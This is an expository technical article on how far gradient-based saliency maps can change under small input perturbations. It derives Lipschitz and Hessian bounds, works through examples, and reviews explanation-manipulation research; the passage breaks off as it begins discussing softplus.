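# Bounding how far a saliency map can change: local Lipschitz constants, Hessians and training penalties

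## Saliency maps, small input changes and the question of stability

A saliency map is a set of numbers, one for each input feature of a machine-learning model, that shows how strongly each feature affects the model's output. For an image classifier, the features are pixel values, and people usually view the map as a heatmap. For a model that rates loan applications, they are items such as income and length of employment. The most common way to compute a map is to take the derivative of the output with respect to each feature. A known weakness of these maps is that a change to the input too small for a person to notice can alter the map greatly while leaving the prediction the same. The size of the change in the map depends on how fast the derivatives vary near the input, so a limit on that rate also limits how much a small input change can alter the map.

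### From a score to a map

A neural-network classifier takes an input x, a list of d numbers, and computes a number z_c, called the logit, for each class c. The class with the largest logit is the prediction. A final step, the softmax, converts the logits to probabilities by dividing exp(z_c) by the sum of exp(z_k) over all classes k. An explanation method needs a single number to explain, the score f(x), which may be the predicted class's logit, its probability or the logarithm of that probability. The choice matters because a class's probability can rise just because the logits of other classes fall. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave this as their reason for preferring logits when they generated images typical of a class, and they also used logits for their saliency maps.

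Their paper brought the gradient map to deep image networks. The reasoning starts from a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, where the size of the weight wᵢ is plainly the importance of pixel i. A deep network is far from linear overall, but very close to a given input it is nearly so:

f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)·δ

Here δ is a small change to the input, and the gradient ∇f(x) is the list of partial derivatives ∂f/∂xᵢ. The gradient takes the place of the weights, and one backward pass through the network computes all d entries. To draw the map, Simonyan and colleagues took the absolute value of each entry and, for colour images, kept the largest of the three colour channels at each pixel. The term "saliency map" on its own means the gradient itself, including signs.

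The survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) uses f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1) as a test case. The gradient is (x₂, x₁), so the saliency map at that point is (1, 1), which assigns equal importance to both features.

Several other methods reuse the gradient. Gradient×Input multiplies each derivative by the value of its feature (the sign ⊙ means entry by entry):

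x ⊙ ∇f(x)

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) presents the product of gradient and input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were zero. For a linear model, the product gives each feature's exact contribution, but for x₁x₂ at (1, 1) the entries add up to 2, although setting both features to zero lowers the score by only 1. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) also point out in *SmoothGrad* that if black has the value 0, multiplying by the input means the map can never highlight a black ball on a white background.

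Integrated Gradients deals with a different defect. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate it with f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU(z) is the larger of z and 0. As x goes from 0 to 2 the score climbs from 0 to 1, but the function is already flat at x = 2, so the gradient there is zero and the only feature in the model seems not to matter. Their remedy is to average the gradient along the straight line from a baseline x′, a neutral input such as a black image, to x:

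IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The entries sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property known as completeness, so the feature in the ReLU example now gets its full credit of 1. However, the entries depend on the choice of baseline. Sarpong and Commey show that for x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the two features share the credit equally under the baseline (0, 0), but x₂ gets all of it under (1, 0).

SmoothGrad, the method of Smilkov and colleagues, averages the gradient over n noisy copies of the input:

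(1/n) · Σₖ ∇f(x + ηₖ)

Each ηₖ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. They judged the maps by eye and preferred a σ of 10–20% of the range of pixel values. Beyond about 50 copies, they saw little further change. To motivate the method, they took a photograph and a second version that looked identical to a person, moved from one to the other in a straight line, and plotted the derivatives for a single pixel along the way. The network classified every image along the line correctly, but the derivatives varied by amounts that were large even compared with the largest entry in the map. They suspected that much of the speckle in gradient maps is meaningless local variation of this sort, but they left open the possibility that it accurately shows what the network uses.

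These methods are still the usual ones. *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks* (2026) lists Gradient×Input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad as the notable extensions of the plain gradient. The complaint is also still current. *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi, 2026) describes maps from the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients as often noisy and unstable.

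### Measuring small changes and rates of change

The perturbation budget ε is the largest size allowed for the input change δ. Size is measured by the Euclidean norm ‖δ‖, the square root of the sum of squared entries, and the inputs within distance ε of x form a ball. With x = (1, 1) and ε = 0.1, the change δ = (0.06, 0.08) has length exactly 0.1, so x + δ is on the edge of the ball. Some researchers instead cap each feature's change separately (the maximum norm), and the two kinds of budget differ greatly for images. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so a cap of 0.03 on the change to each value permits a Euclidean change of up to 0.03 × √150,528, or about 11.6.

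A function's Lipschitz constant is the smallest number that limits how fast the function can change. For the score on the ball it is L, the smallest number such that

|f(y) − f(z)| ≤ L‖y − z‖ for all y and z in the ball.

The Lipschitz constant depends on the region. The function x² has the constant 4 between 0 and 2, but no finite constant on the whole number line, because it keeps getting steeper. If the score is differentiable, the length of the saliency map is at most L everywhere in the ball.

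The gradient has a Lipschitz constant of its own, K:

‖∇f(y) − ∇f(z)‖ ≤ K‖y − z‖ for all y and z in the ball.

K limits how far the map can move. A linear model has K = 0, since its gradient is the same everywhere. Sarpong and Commey list a condition of this form among the axioms that researchers have proposed for attribution methods. They write L for the constant and require one constant for all inputs instead of one per ball. They note that plain gradients fail it in practice.

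A small L does not guarantee a small K. For example, the score f(x) = 0.01·sin(100x) stays between −0.01 and 0.01, and its slope, cos(100x), never exceeds 1 in size, so L is at most 1. But K is 100 on any ball that contains a point where the sine reaches 1 or −1. Between x = 0 and x = 0.0314, the score starts at zero and returns to zero, while the slope goes from 1 to −1. A person reading the map would conclude that the feature raises the score at the first point and lowers it at the second.

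With many features, the rates at which the gradient changes form a matrix, the Hessian H. Its entry in row i and column j, ∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ, is how fast the derivative for feature i changes as feature j changes. For f = x₁x₂, the Hessian has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it, because each feature's derivative is the value of the other feature.

When the second derivatives are continuous, H is symmetric, so it has d perpendicular directions along which it only stretches, shrinks or flips vectors. The scaling factors are its eigenvalues. In the example, H sends (1, 1) to itself, which gives an eigenvalue of 1, and sends (1, −1) to (−1, 1), which gives an eigenvalue of −1. The score curves upwards along directions with positive eigenvalues and downwards along those with negative ones.

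The size of H is commonly measured by its spectral norm or its Frobenius norm. The spectral norm is the most that H can stretch a vector of length 1, which for a symmetric matrix is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. The largest spectral norm of H in the ball determines K. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. For example, a matrix with 3 and 4 on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere has spectral norm 4 and Frobenius norm 5. The Frobenius norm is always at least as large as the spectral norm and can be up to √d times as large, which is a factor of 388 for the image above. A limit that uses the Frobenius norm is therefore valid but may be very loose.

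### The worst change within a budget

With these symbols the question of stability becomes an optimisation problem:

maximise ‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and the same predicted class at x + δ as at x.

An explanation attack searches for such a δ. The largest map change it finds is a lower bound on the true maximum, since a better search might have found a larger one. The constant K gives an upper bound, because no input change within the budget can move the map by more than Kε. This upper bound ignores the condition on the prediction, but it remains valid because the condition only removes candidates for δ.

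For x₁x₂, the distance between the maps at two points always equals the distance between the points, so K = 1 and a budget of 0.1 allows the map to move by up to 0.1. With δ = (0.07, −0.07), the score only falls from 1 to 0.995, but the map goes from (1, 1) to (0.93, 1.07), so two features that had tied now differ by 15%. The score barely changes because δ is perpendicular to the gradient, the direction in which the score rises fastest, but this does not limit the change in the map.

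The distance can be defined in different ways. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) limits the input change in the maximum norm but leaves the measure of change in the map open. One measure it uses is how many of the k most important pixels drop out of the top k. The paper also rescales each map so that its entries sum to 1, because a viewer cares about relative importance. A limit of Kε does not carry over directly to a rescaled map, since dividing by a small total magnifies any difference. The limit does still hold after taking absolute values, or keeping the largest colour channel as Simonyan and colleagues did, because neither step can increase the Euclidean distance between two maps.

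### How researchers found the problem

Ghorbani and colleagues posted their paper in October 2017 and published it at the AAAI conference in 2019. They tested the plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, a method that compares each neuron's activation with a reference value. On 512 ImageNet photographs that a pretrained network had classified correctly, they could change the maps drastically without changing the predicted label. Integrated Gradients was the most robust of the three, but its maps changed too.

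Their control condition is perhaps the more troubling result. They shifted each pixel up or down at random by a fixed amount, without any search. At a shift of 8, the original and perturbed images shared on average fewer than 30% of their 1,000 most salient pixels, for all three methods. The overall shape of the maps survived random noise fairly well, so this figure partly reflects changes in fine detail. Still, ordinary sensor noise could change which individual pixels such a map highlights.

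Ghorbani and colleagues attributed the fragility to the network rather than to the method of drawing maps. A gradient map correctly measures the network's sensitivity at the input where it is computed. If the maps at x and x + δ differ wildly, then so does the network's sensitivity at these two inputs, even though they look the same. On this view, a different method of drawing maps would not remove the fragility.

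Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, showed that the new map could be almost anything. They made the map of a dog photograph resemble that of a cat photograph, and turned another map into a picture of the words "this explanation was manipulated". They manipulated maps from six methods, including the gradient, Gradient×Input and Integrated Gradients, using 100 randomly selected images for each. Their main experiments used one network and ImageNet, and results were comparable on three other architectures and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images.

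They also required the network's whole output, not just the label, to stay nearly the same. If only the label is fixed, they argued, the rest of the output can drift, and a changed map might then faithfully reflect a changed output. Ghorbani and colleagues had reported that the network's confidence did not change significantly, so the two groups disagree about how serious this drift was. In the 2019 experiments by Dombrowski's group, every classification stayed the same and the median change in the whole output vector was about 0.001, so for practical purposes a changed output cannot explain the changed maps.

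*Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations* (Babadi and Karimipour, 2026) reports the same weakness in the heatmaps of CLIP, a family of models that match images with text, so the problem is not limited to gradients or older image classifiers.

### Who needs a stable map, and against what

Ghorbani and colleagues give the example of a pathologist. A network classifies a tissue image as malignant, and its saliency map highlights one region, which the doctor may use to decide where to take a biopsy. If a second image that looks identical gets the same diagnosis but a map that highlights a different region, the doctor has no good reason to trust either location. This can happen even if nobody has tampered with the images.

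Credit applicants can have a motive to manipulate a saliency map. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) considers settings where the law requires an explanation. An applicant could adjust the input so that the decision appears to rest on a forbidden feature such as sex or race, and the map would then be weak evidence for an auditor. A steadier map may not always be better, but an auditor at least needs to know how far the map could have moved.

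A lender can also cheat by altering the model. Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues distinguish input manipulation, where the network stays fixed and x changes, from model manipulation, where someone changes the weights to alter the maps while keeping the predictions the same. L and K, and every bound built on them, cover only changes to the input. Suppose two columns of a loan dataset always hold equal numbers, and only the second can lawfully be used. If a lender replaces f = 2x₁ with f = 2x₂, every real applicant's score stays the same, but the map changes from (2, 0) to (0, 2). Both models are linear, so K is zero before and after the swap.

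## How the Hessian limits the change in a saliency map

Each of the lender's two linear models has a saliency map that is the same at every input. In nonlinear models, the map changes with the input, and the Hessian gives the rate of change. Integrating this rate along a path between two inputs gives the exact change in the map, from which we can derive a guaranteed bound. This argument works for any score with continuous second derivatives, although the values of H, L and K depend on the score. It does not apply directly to ReLU networks, because their gradients are discontinuous.

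### From the Hessian to a guaranteed bound

Take an input x and a change δ of length at most ε, and move from x to x + δ in a straight line. After a fraction t of the journey the input is x + tδ and the map is ∇f(x + tδ). By the chain rule, the map changes with t at the rate H(x + tδ)δ, which is the Hessian at the current position multiplied by the direction of travel. Integrating this rate over the whole journey gives the change in the map:

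∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) = ∫₀¹ H(x + tδ)δ dt

This equation is exact. To turn it into a bound, note first that the length of an integral is at most the integral of the lengths. Next, Hδ is never longer than ‖H‖‖δ‖, where ‖H‖ from here on means the spectral norm. Finally, every point on the line lies in the ball, so the Hessian along the line is never larger than the largest Hessian in the ball. Together these steps give

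‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ ∫₀¹ ‖H(x + tδ)‖‖δ‖ dt ≤ ε · max ‖H(y)‖ over all y in the ball.

The maximum on the right is exactly K. It is at least K because the same argument works for any two points of the ball, since the line between them stays inside. It is also at most K. At any point p inside the ball, H(p) has a unit eigenvector v whose eigenvalue is largest in absolute value. A tiny step of length h along v changes the map by about h‖H(p)‖, so K cannot be smaller than ‖H(p)‖. By continuity, this also holds for points on the ball's edge. The bound is therefore Kε, as in the previous section, with K now expressed in terms of second derivatives.

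In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues derive a version of this bound for any smooth curve from x to x + δ, such as one through the successive steps of an explanation attack. They assume that the Frobenius norm of H stays below some number H* at every possible input, and conclude that the map changes by at most H* times the length of the curve. The map at x + δ does not depend on the route taken, so the straight line gives the tightest bound because it is the shortest. It is also enough to bound the Hessian in the ball, a much weaker requirement than bounding it everywhere.

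### A worked example

Consider a score with two features,

f(x) = 2x₁ + x₂ + ½xᵀHx, with H = [[3, 1], [1, 3]],

where the two inner brackets are the rows of H. Multiplied out, the last term is 1.5x₁² + x₁x₂ + 1.5x₂². The map is (2 + 3x₁ + x₂, 1 + x₁ + 3x₂), which at x = 0 equals (2, 1). The budget is ε = 0.1. Since H is the same everywhere, the integral reduces to Hδ.

The eigenvalues of H are 4, in the direction (1, 1), and 2, in the direction (1, −1). The worst input change of length at most ε = 0.1 is δ = (0.071, 0.071), which lies along the first direction and moves the map to about (2.28, 1.28). The map moves a distance of 4 × 0.1 = 0.4, which is exactly the bound Kε. An input change of the same length in the other direction moves the map by only 0.2.

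The Frobenius norm of H is √(9 + 1 + 1 + 9) = √20, or about 4.47, which gives a bound of 0.447. In this two-feature example, that is about 12% larger than the spectral-norm bound of 0.4, because the Frobenius bound combines the largest possible change in each entry of the map as if they could all happen together. The first entry changes by (3, 1)·δ, which is at most √10 × 0.1 = 0.316, and by symmetry the second entry has the same limit. Two changes of 0.316 combine to a length of 0.447. But the first entry reaches its limit when δ points along (3, 1) and the second when δ points along (1, 3), so no single δ can produce both changes.

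### What the Hessian at x can predict

In most networks H varies from point to point, and finding its maximum over a ball is hard. The Hessian at x alone is far easier to work with. If H hardly changes over the ball, then

∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) ≈ H(x)δ

and the largest predicted change within the budget is ε‖H(x)‖. Ghorbani and colleagues used this first-order estimate to explain why their attacks succeed. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, present the same quantity as an upper limit in their Theorem 3: ε times the largest absolute eigenvalue of the Hessian at x. The theorem carries the qualification "with the first-order Taylor approximation", and the first step of its proof is an approximate equality. It is an estimate, then, and the true change can be larger.

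How much larger depends on the third derivatives. Suppose the Hessian changes at a rate of at most M, so that ‖H(y) − H(z)‖ ≤ M‖y − z‖ for all y and z in the ball. After a fraction t of the journey the Hessian then differs from H(x) by at most Mtε. Putting this into the integral bounds the error of the estimate:

‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x) − H(x)δ‖ ≤ ∫₀¹ Mtε · ε dt = ½Mε²

The map therefore changes by at most ε‖H(x)‖ + ½Mε². Halving the budget ε halves the first term and quarters the second, so the first term alone becomes a better estimate of the largest change as ε shrinks. For a quadratic score, M is zero and this estimate is exact.

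Adding 10x₁³ to the example shows the effect of the remainder. At x = 0 this changes neither the map nor the Hessian, so the estimate is still 0.4. But the top-left entry of H is now 3 + 60x₁, which gives M = 60 and a guaranteed limit of 0.4 + ½ × 60 × 0.01 = 0.7. The true worst change is about 0.62. The bound from K is looser. The spectral norm of H reaches 9.16 at (0.1, 0), on the edge of the ball, so Kε is 0.92. This bound treats the Hessian as if it were as large along the whole path from the centre as at its worst point, although its norm at the centre is only 4. So if M is known, the Hessian at x plus the remainder can give a better guarantee than K.

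Without M, the estimate can fail completely. The score 0.01·sin(100x) from the earlier section has a second derivative of zero at x = 0, so the first-order estimate of the map's change there is zero. But the slope falls from 1 to −1, a change of 2, within a budget of ε = 0.0314, for which Kε is 3.14.

The distinction is easy to lose. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *SAFARI*, a paper on measuring the robustness of explanations, define K correctly as a constant for the whole ball. They apply it to a loss instead of a class score, and prove a useful inequality that holds for either:

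|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖ε + ½Kε²

In the original two-feature example, the right-hand side is 0.244, and the score can rise by 0.243. The paper then suggests using the Frobenius norm of the Hessian at x as K, but this norm does not bound the change over the ball. For the sine score at x = 0, for example, it is zero. Reducing it in training, which is the paper's intended use, may still be sensible.

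### A gentle score can have an unstable map

No formula that uses L alone can bound K, although such a bound would be convenient because researchers have put much more work into controlling L. The earlier sine score was one counterexample. In its general form, f(x) = sin(kx)/k for any positive k, L stays at 1 while K = k on any ball that contains a peak or a trough, so increasing k makes K as large as one likes.

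Theorem 1 of Wang and colleagues appears to contradict this. It states that if the score is Lipschitz with constant L in a ball around x, then the saliency map is Lipschitz there with a constant λ of order L. (Their λ compares the map at x with the map at other points of the ball, so it is at most K.) The proof takes x* to be the point where the ratio

‖∇f(x) − ∇f(x*)‖ / ‖x − x*‖

is largest, so that λ is the value of this ratio. The triangle inequality then limits the numerator to the sum of the two gradients' lengths. Neither length exceeds L, and therefore

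λ ≤ 2L/‖x − x*‖.

The proof is sound up to this point, provided that x* exists. The last step, concluding that λ is proportional to L, wrongly treats the distance ‖x − x*‖ as a constant. The distance depends on the function and can be tiny.

For the sine score at x = 0, the ratio is largest at a distance of about 2.33/k, where it is about 0.72k. The inequality from the proof gives 0.86k, which is correct and fairly tight, but both numbers grow with k while L remains 1. At x = π/(2k), the top of the first peak, the ratio rises towards k as the second point approaches x, so there is no maximising point x*, and 2L divided by the distance goes to infinity.

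What survives of the theorem is the bound on the numerator:

‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ 2L

The bound 2L holds for every δ in the ball, and the sine score attains it. It is seldom useful, because it does not go to zero as the input change does. It is also always large enough to allow the map to reverse to −∇f(x), since L is at least the map's length. In the two-feature example, L is about 2.62 on the ball, so the bound is about 5.2, while the largest actual change is 0.4. The bound is tighter than Kε only when ε is greater than 2L/K.

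The error does not affect Wang and colleagues' training penalty, because they motivate it with the Hessian eigenvalues of Theorem 3. It does weaken their result on when SmoothGrad is more robust than the plain gradient. That result compares an upper bound for SmoothGrad with the expression 2L/‖x − x*‖ for the plain gradient, and comparing two upper bounds does not establish which map changes less.

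There is a relation in the other direction. If one knows the map at x, then K limits L, because the gradient anywhere in the ball is the gradient at x plus a change of at most Kε:

L ≤ ‖∇f(x)‖ + Kε

In the example this gives 2.64, close to the actual 2.62. K and one saliency map are therefore enough to bound how much both the map and the score can change.

L is more useful for attribution methods that do not differentiate the score. Some methods remove a feature, for example by replacing it with a fixed value, and record how much the score drops. A change δ in the input alters the scores before and after removal by at most Lε each, so the drop changes by at most 2Lε, regardless of the second derivatives. The stability analysis in *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (2023) assumes that the score is Lipschitz and bounded, but assumes nothing about its gradient. Most deep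 networks are Lipschitz, including those with ReLU activations.

### Integrated Gradients needs both constants

Integrated Gradients multiplies x − u, where u is the baseline, by the average gradient on the line from u to x. Write A(x) for that average. When x changes to x + δ, both factors change, and one can separate the two effects by adding and subtracting the same term:

IG(x + δ) − IG(x) = δ ⊙ A(x + δ) + (x − u) ⊙ (A(x + δ) − A(x))

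The first part is easy. An average of gradients is no longer than L, so the product with δ has length at most Lε.

For the second part, compare the old path with the new one. Both start at u, so at the beginning they coincide, and after a fraction α of the way they are αδ apart. The gradients at these two points differ by at most Kαε. Averaging over α from 0 to 1 gives ½Kε, where the factor ½ reflects that the two paths are, on average, only half as far apart as their endpoints. Multiplying by x − u and adding the first part gives

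‖IG(x + δ) − IG(x)‖ ≤ (L + ½K‖x − u‖)ε.

Here L and K must hold over the whole region that the paths cross, rather than over the ball alone. This region consists of the ball and every line segment from u to a point in it. If the baseline u is a black image, the region extends to black, so a network that is smooth near every photograph but very uneven near black would get a poor bound.

In the two-feature example with x = 0 and the baseline u = (−1, 0), the attribution is (0.5, 0). The distance to the baseline is 1, K is 4 and L is 2.62, so the bound is (2.62 + 2) × 0.1 = 0.46. The true worst change is about 0.22. The 0.46 is not comparable with the 0.4 for the plain gradient, because Integrated Gradients measures contributions to the score, while the gradient measures the score's rate of change.

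Replacing ‖x − u‖ with the largest absolute entry of x − u makes the bound much tighter for images. The bound still holds because multiplying a vector entry by entry by x − u scales its length by at most that value. For a 224 × 224 colour image with values between 0 and 1 and a black baseline, the largest entry is at most 1, whereas ‖x − u‖ can be as much as 388.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*, prove a bound of this refined kind for each feature separately. If the inputs lie in a box whose side for feature i has length sᵢ, and the derivative for feature i is at most Mᵢ in magnitude, then that feature's attribution has a Lipschitz constant of at most Mᵢ + ½sᵢK. They also show that for networks with ReLU or maximum operations, whose gradients can jump, the attribution may have no finite Lipschitz constant, even though it averages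 the gradient along a path.

The expression L + ½K‖x − u‖ also appears in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026), where it bounds a different quantity. Their method divides each increase in the score along the path among the features, using weights whose evenness depends on a temperature τ. When the input changes, the attribution changes because the score rises differently along the new path and because the weights shift. The expression, multiplied by the size of the input change, bounds the first effect, and the bound on the second shrinks as τ grows. Both bounds omit terms of second order in the size of the input change. In principle, a user could calculate from L and K how large the second effect can be for a given τ. But Myana and colleagues chose τ by experiment, because both constants are generally intractable for deep networks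 and the best balance between stability and detail depends on the case.

### What single-layer formulas leave out

Bhusal and colleagues use the logit as the score and derive their bounds for a model with one layer and one output, f(x) = h(w·x), where w is a list of weights and h is a smooth activation function. For the plain gradient they obtain

‖∇f(x + δ) − ∇f(x)‖ ≤ max|h″| · ‖w‖² · ‖δ‖

and for Integrated Gradients

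‖IG(x + δ) − IG(x)‖ ≤ (max|h′| · ‖w‖ + ½ max|h″| · ‖w‖² · ‖x − u‖) · ‖δ‖.

Both formulas are special cases of the general bounds. The gradient of this model is h′(w·x)w, so L is at most max|h′|·‖w‖. The Hessian is h″(w·x)wwᵀ, which stretches vectors only along w, so K is at most max|h″|·‖w‖². Substituting these values into Kε and (L + ½K‖x − u‖)ε gives the two formulas. The bounds therefore have the same form without the restriction to one layer, but with one layer, one can read L and K off the weights and the activation function, which is not possible for a deep network.

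The single-layer model also poorly illustrates an explanation attack, because its map is always a multiple of w. An input change can scale every entry by the same factor or flip all the signs together, but it cannot move importance from one feature to another.

The same peculiarity affects an argument that Ghorbani and colleagues make about the number of features. For the single-layer model, the first-order estimate of the relative change in a feature's importance is

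(w·δ) h″(w·x)/h′(w·x).

They choose δ to shift each feature by ε in the direction of the sign of its weight. Then w·δ is ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which can grow in proportion to √d when the Euclidean length of w is fixed. They conclude that saliency maps of high-dimensional inputs are especially fragile. But the expression is the same for every feature, so the map does not change at all once it is rescaled to sum to 1, as in their own experiments. The growth with d also comes from how they measure the size of δ. A shift of ε in each of d features has Euclidean length ε√d. If the Euclidean length of δ is limited to ε instead, w·δ is at most ε‖w‖, which does not grow with d when ‖w‖ is fixed.

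The conclusion still holds for attacks that shift every pixel a little, because the general bound for those attacks becomes Kε√d. As they had expected, Ghorbani and colleagues found the small CIFAR-10 images more robust than the much larger ImageNet ones. But they used different networks for the two datasets, so the number of pixels is not the only possible cause.

### When the attacker must keep the output fixed

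The bounds so far cover every input change within the budget, but an attacker who wants to leave the output unchanged can use only some of those changes. Dombrowski and colleagues derived a separate bound for this case in their 2019 paper, partly because they objected to limiting K. A map with a small K is insensitive to every small input change, including changes that alter the output substantially. They argued that an explanation should reflect such changes, and that only the map's change between inputs with the same output needs a limit.

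The inputs with the same score as x form a surface S with d − 1 dimensions. With two features it is a curve, like a contour line on a map of a hillside. The gradient is perpendicular to S at every point, since moving along the surface does not change the score. Dombrowski and colleagues divide the gradient by its length, n = ∇f/‖∇f‖, so that only its direction matters. As the input moves along S in a unit direction v, this normalised gradient changes at the rate

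(Hv − (n·Hv)n)/‖∇f‖.

The subtracted term is the part of Hv that would only lengthen or shorten the gradient. What remains is the Hessian restricted to directions along the surface and divided by the length of the gradient. Up to a sign convention, its d − 1 eigenvalues are the principal curvatures of S, which measure how sharply the surface bends in different directions. Let κ be the largest absolute value of a principal curvature on the part of S inside the ball. Adding up the changes along the surface, as in the first derivation, gives

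‖n(p) − n(x)‖ ≤ κ · (distance from x to p along S)

for any point p on that part of S. The theorem requires the part of S inside the ball to be in one piece and the gradient there never to be shorter than some positive number. For networks with softplus activations, Dombrowski and colleagues also prove that κ is at most the parameter β times a constant that depends on the weights.

In the two-feature example, the direction along the contour at x = 0 is (1, −2)/√5. The Hessian in that direction is 2.2 and the gradient has length √5, so the curvature is 0.98. It rises to 1.08 at one end of the contour within the ball, δ = (0.040, −0.092), where the score is still 0 and the map is (2.03, 0.77). The normalised gradient has changed by 0.103, just under the bound of 0.108. The map itself, before normalisation, has moved by 0.24, which is 40% less than the 0.4 the attacker could achieve if the score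 were allowed to change.

The curvature bound behaves differently from Kε. Multiplying the score by 10 multiplies K by 10 but does not change the surface S or its curvature. A short gradient also makes the curvature large even where the Hessian is modest. If the linear part of the example were 0.2x₁ + 0.1x₂, K would still be 4, but the curvature at x = 0 would be 9.8, because the same absolute change turns a short gradient through a much larger angle than a long one. The theorem therefore requires a minimum length for the gradient.

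The bound also uses distance along the surface S, while the budget limits only straight-line distance. In the example the two distances are nearly equal, but if S folds back on itself, two inputs can be close in a straight line and far apart along the surface. Dombrowski and colleagues give this as one reason why nearly identical inputs can have very different maps. It also means κε is a guaranteed bound for a budget of ε only if one can show separately that S has no such folds within the ball.

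Real attacks also do not stay exactly on the surface. Those in the 2019 paper changed the output slightly, so the theorem does not strictly cover them. In the 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues went back to bounding the full Hessian, and they say one advantage over their earlier result is that this bound allows for small changes in the output. However, it again limits the map's response to every small input change, which they had objected to before.

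How much a fixed output limits an attacker depends on the angle between the gradient and the direction in which the map changes fastest. In the two-feature example the angle is only 18 degrees, so a step in the direction that changes the map fastest lies mostly along the gradient and also changes the score. In the single-layer model the two directions coincide. Ghorbani and colleagues measured this angle for 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, using a network with softplus activations, and report that the two directions can be orthogonal. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle, so this result is not very surprising. Whatever the reason, if the direction that changes the map fastest is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, keeping the score fixed rules out almost nothing, and Kε is about as relevant to an attacker who keeps the score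 fixed as to one who lets it change.

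## Networks with kinks: ReLU, softplus and smoothing by noise

The bound Kε does not apply directly to networks whose hidden units use the ReLU activation, which has a kink at zero. The Hessian of a logit in these networks is zero at almost every input, so the first-order estimate of how far the saliency map can change is also zero there. That estimate is not a guarantee, and the 2019 attacks by Dombrowski's group succeeded on ReLU networks.

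### Constant inside a region, jumping at the edges

Each hidden unit adds a constant to the weighted sum of its inputs to get the pre-activation z, and outputs ReLU(z). The output is z when z is positive (the unit is on) and 0 when z is negative (the unit is off). While no unit switches, the map from input to logits is linear, so each logit has a constant saliency map and a zero Hessian. The inputs with the same pattern of on and off units form a linear region, a convex shape with flat sides. On each side, or edge, some unit has z = 0.

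When the input crosses the edge of unit j, the map jumps by

± (∂f/∂aⱼ) · ∇zⱼ

where aⱼ is the unit's output. The sign is plus if the unit switches on and minus if it switches off. The map at x + δ is the map at x plus all the jumps on the way, so the change is exactly zero until the first edge with a nonzero jump. On a ball that contains no such edge, K is zero. On a ball that contains one, K is infinite, because two inputs on either side of the edge can be as close together as one likes while their maps differ by a fixed amount.

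The first edge is usually very near. Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) calculated the distance to it in *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*. Inside a region each zⱼ is linear in the input, so the distance to its edge is |zⱼ|/‖∇zⱼ‖, and the smallest of these distances over all hidden units is the radius of a ball in which the map provably does not change. For a four-layer network trained on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, the median radius over the 10,000 test images was 0.0006 and the largest was 0.0091. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one pixel by 1/255, a single grey level, moves the input by about 0.004. No two test images had the same logit gradients.

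Dombrowski and colleagues, in their 2020 paper, use a network with two hidden units to show how a map can change although the Hessian is zero:

f(x) = ReLU(w₁·x) + ReLU(w₂·x), with w₁ = (0.71, 0.71) and w₂ = (0.71, −0.71).

At the input (1, −2) only the second unit is on, and the map is (0.71, −0.71). As the input moves in a straight line to (1, 2), the first unit switches on at (1, −1), which adds w₁ to the map, and the second switches off at (1, 1), which removes w₂. The map ends at (0.71, 0.71). The score is 2.12 and the Hessian is zero at both ends, but the derivative with respect to the second feature has changed sign.

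The integral formula of the previous section can still describe this change if we allow the Hessian to contain spikes. The slope of ReLU steps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, and its derivative is a Dirac delta D(z), an idealised spike that is zero everywhere except at 0 and has a total area of 1. For a single unit ReLU(w·x), the Hessian is D(w·x)wwᵀ. Integrating it along a path that crosses the edge once gives the jump in the gradient, which is +w or −w depending on the direction of the crossing.

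From this, Dombrowski and colleagues derive a bound for fully connected ReLU networks. Let P be the product of the Frobenius norms of all the weight matrices. Their theorem states that the squared change in the map is at most P² times the number of kinks on the path. The proof does not quite support this, because it adds up the squares of the jumps, whereas two equal jumps in the same direction double the change and so quadruple its square. The argument does support a bound of P times the number of kinks on the change itself. This bound has little numerical use, because the map is never longer than P. Two maps therefore cannot differ by more than 2P, and counting kinks improves on that limit only when the path has fewer than two kinks. The practical advice they draw from the theorem is to keep the weights small, which follows equally well from the 2P limit.

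A zero Hessian hinders an attacker who searches by gradient descent, because the search needs to know how the map responds to small changes in the input, and the computed response is zero. Dombrowski and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2019 attacks by replacing the ReLU activations with a smooth function during the search. They then tested the finished image on the original ReLU network.

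### Rounding off the kink

The smooth function they used was softplus,

softplus(z) = (1/β) · ln(1 + exp(βz)).

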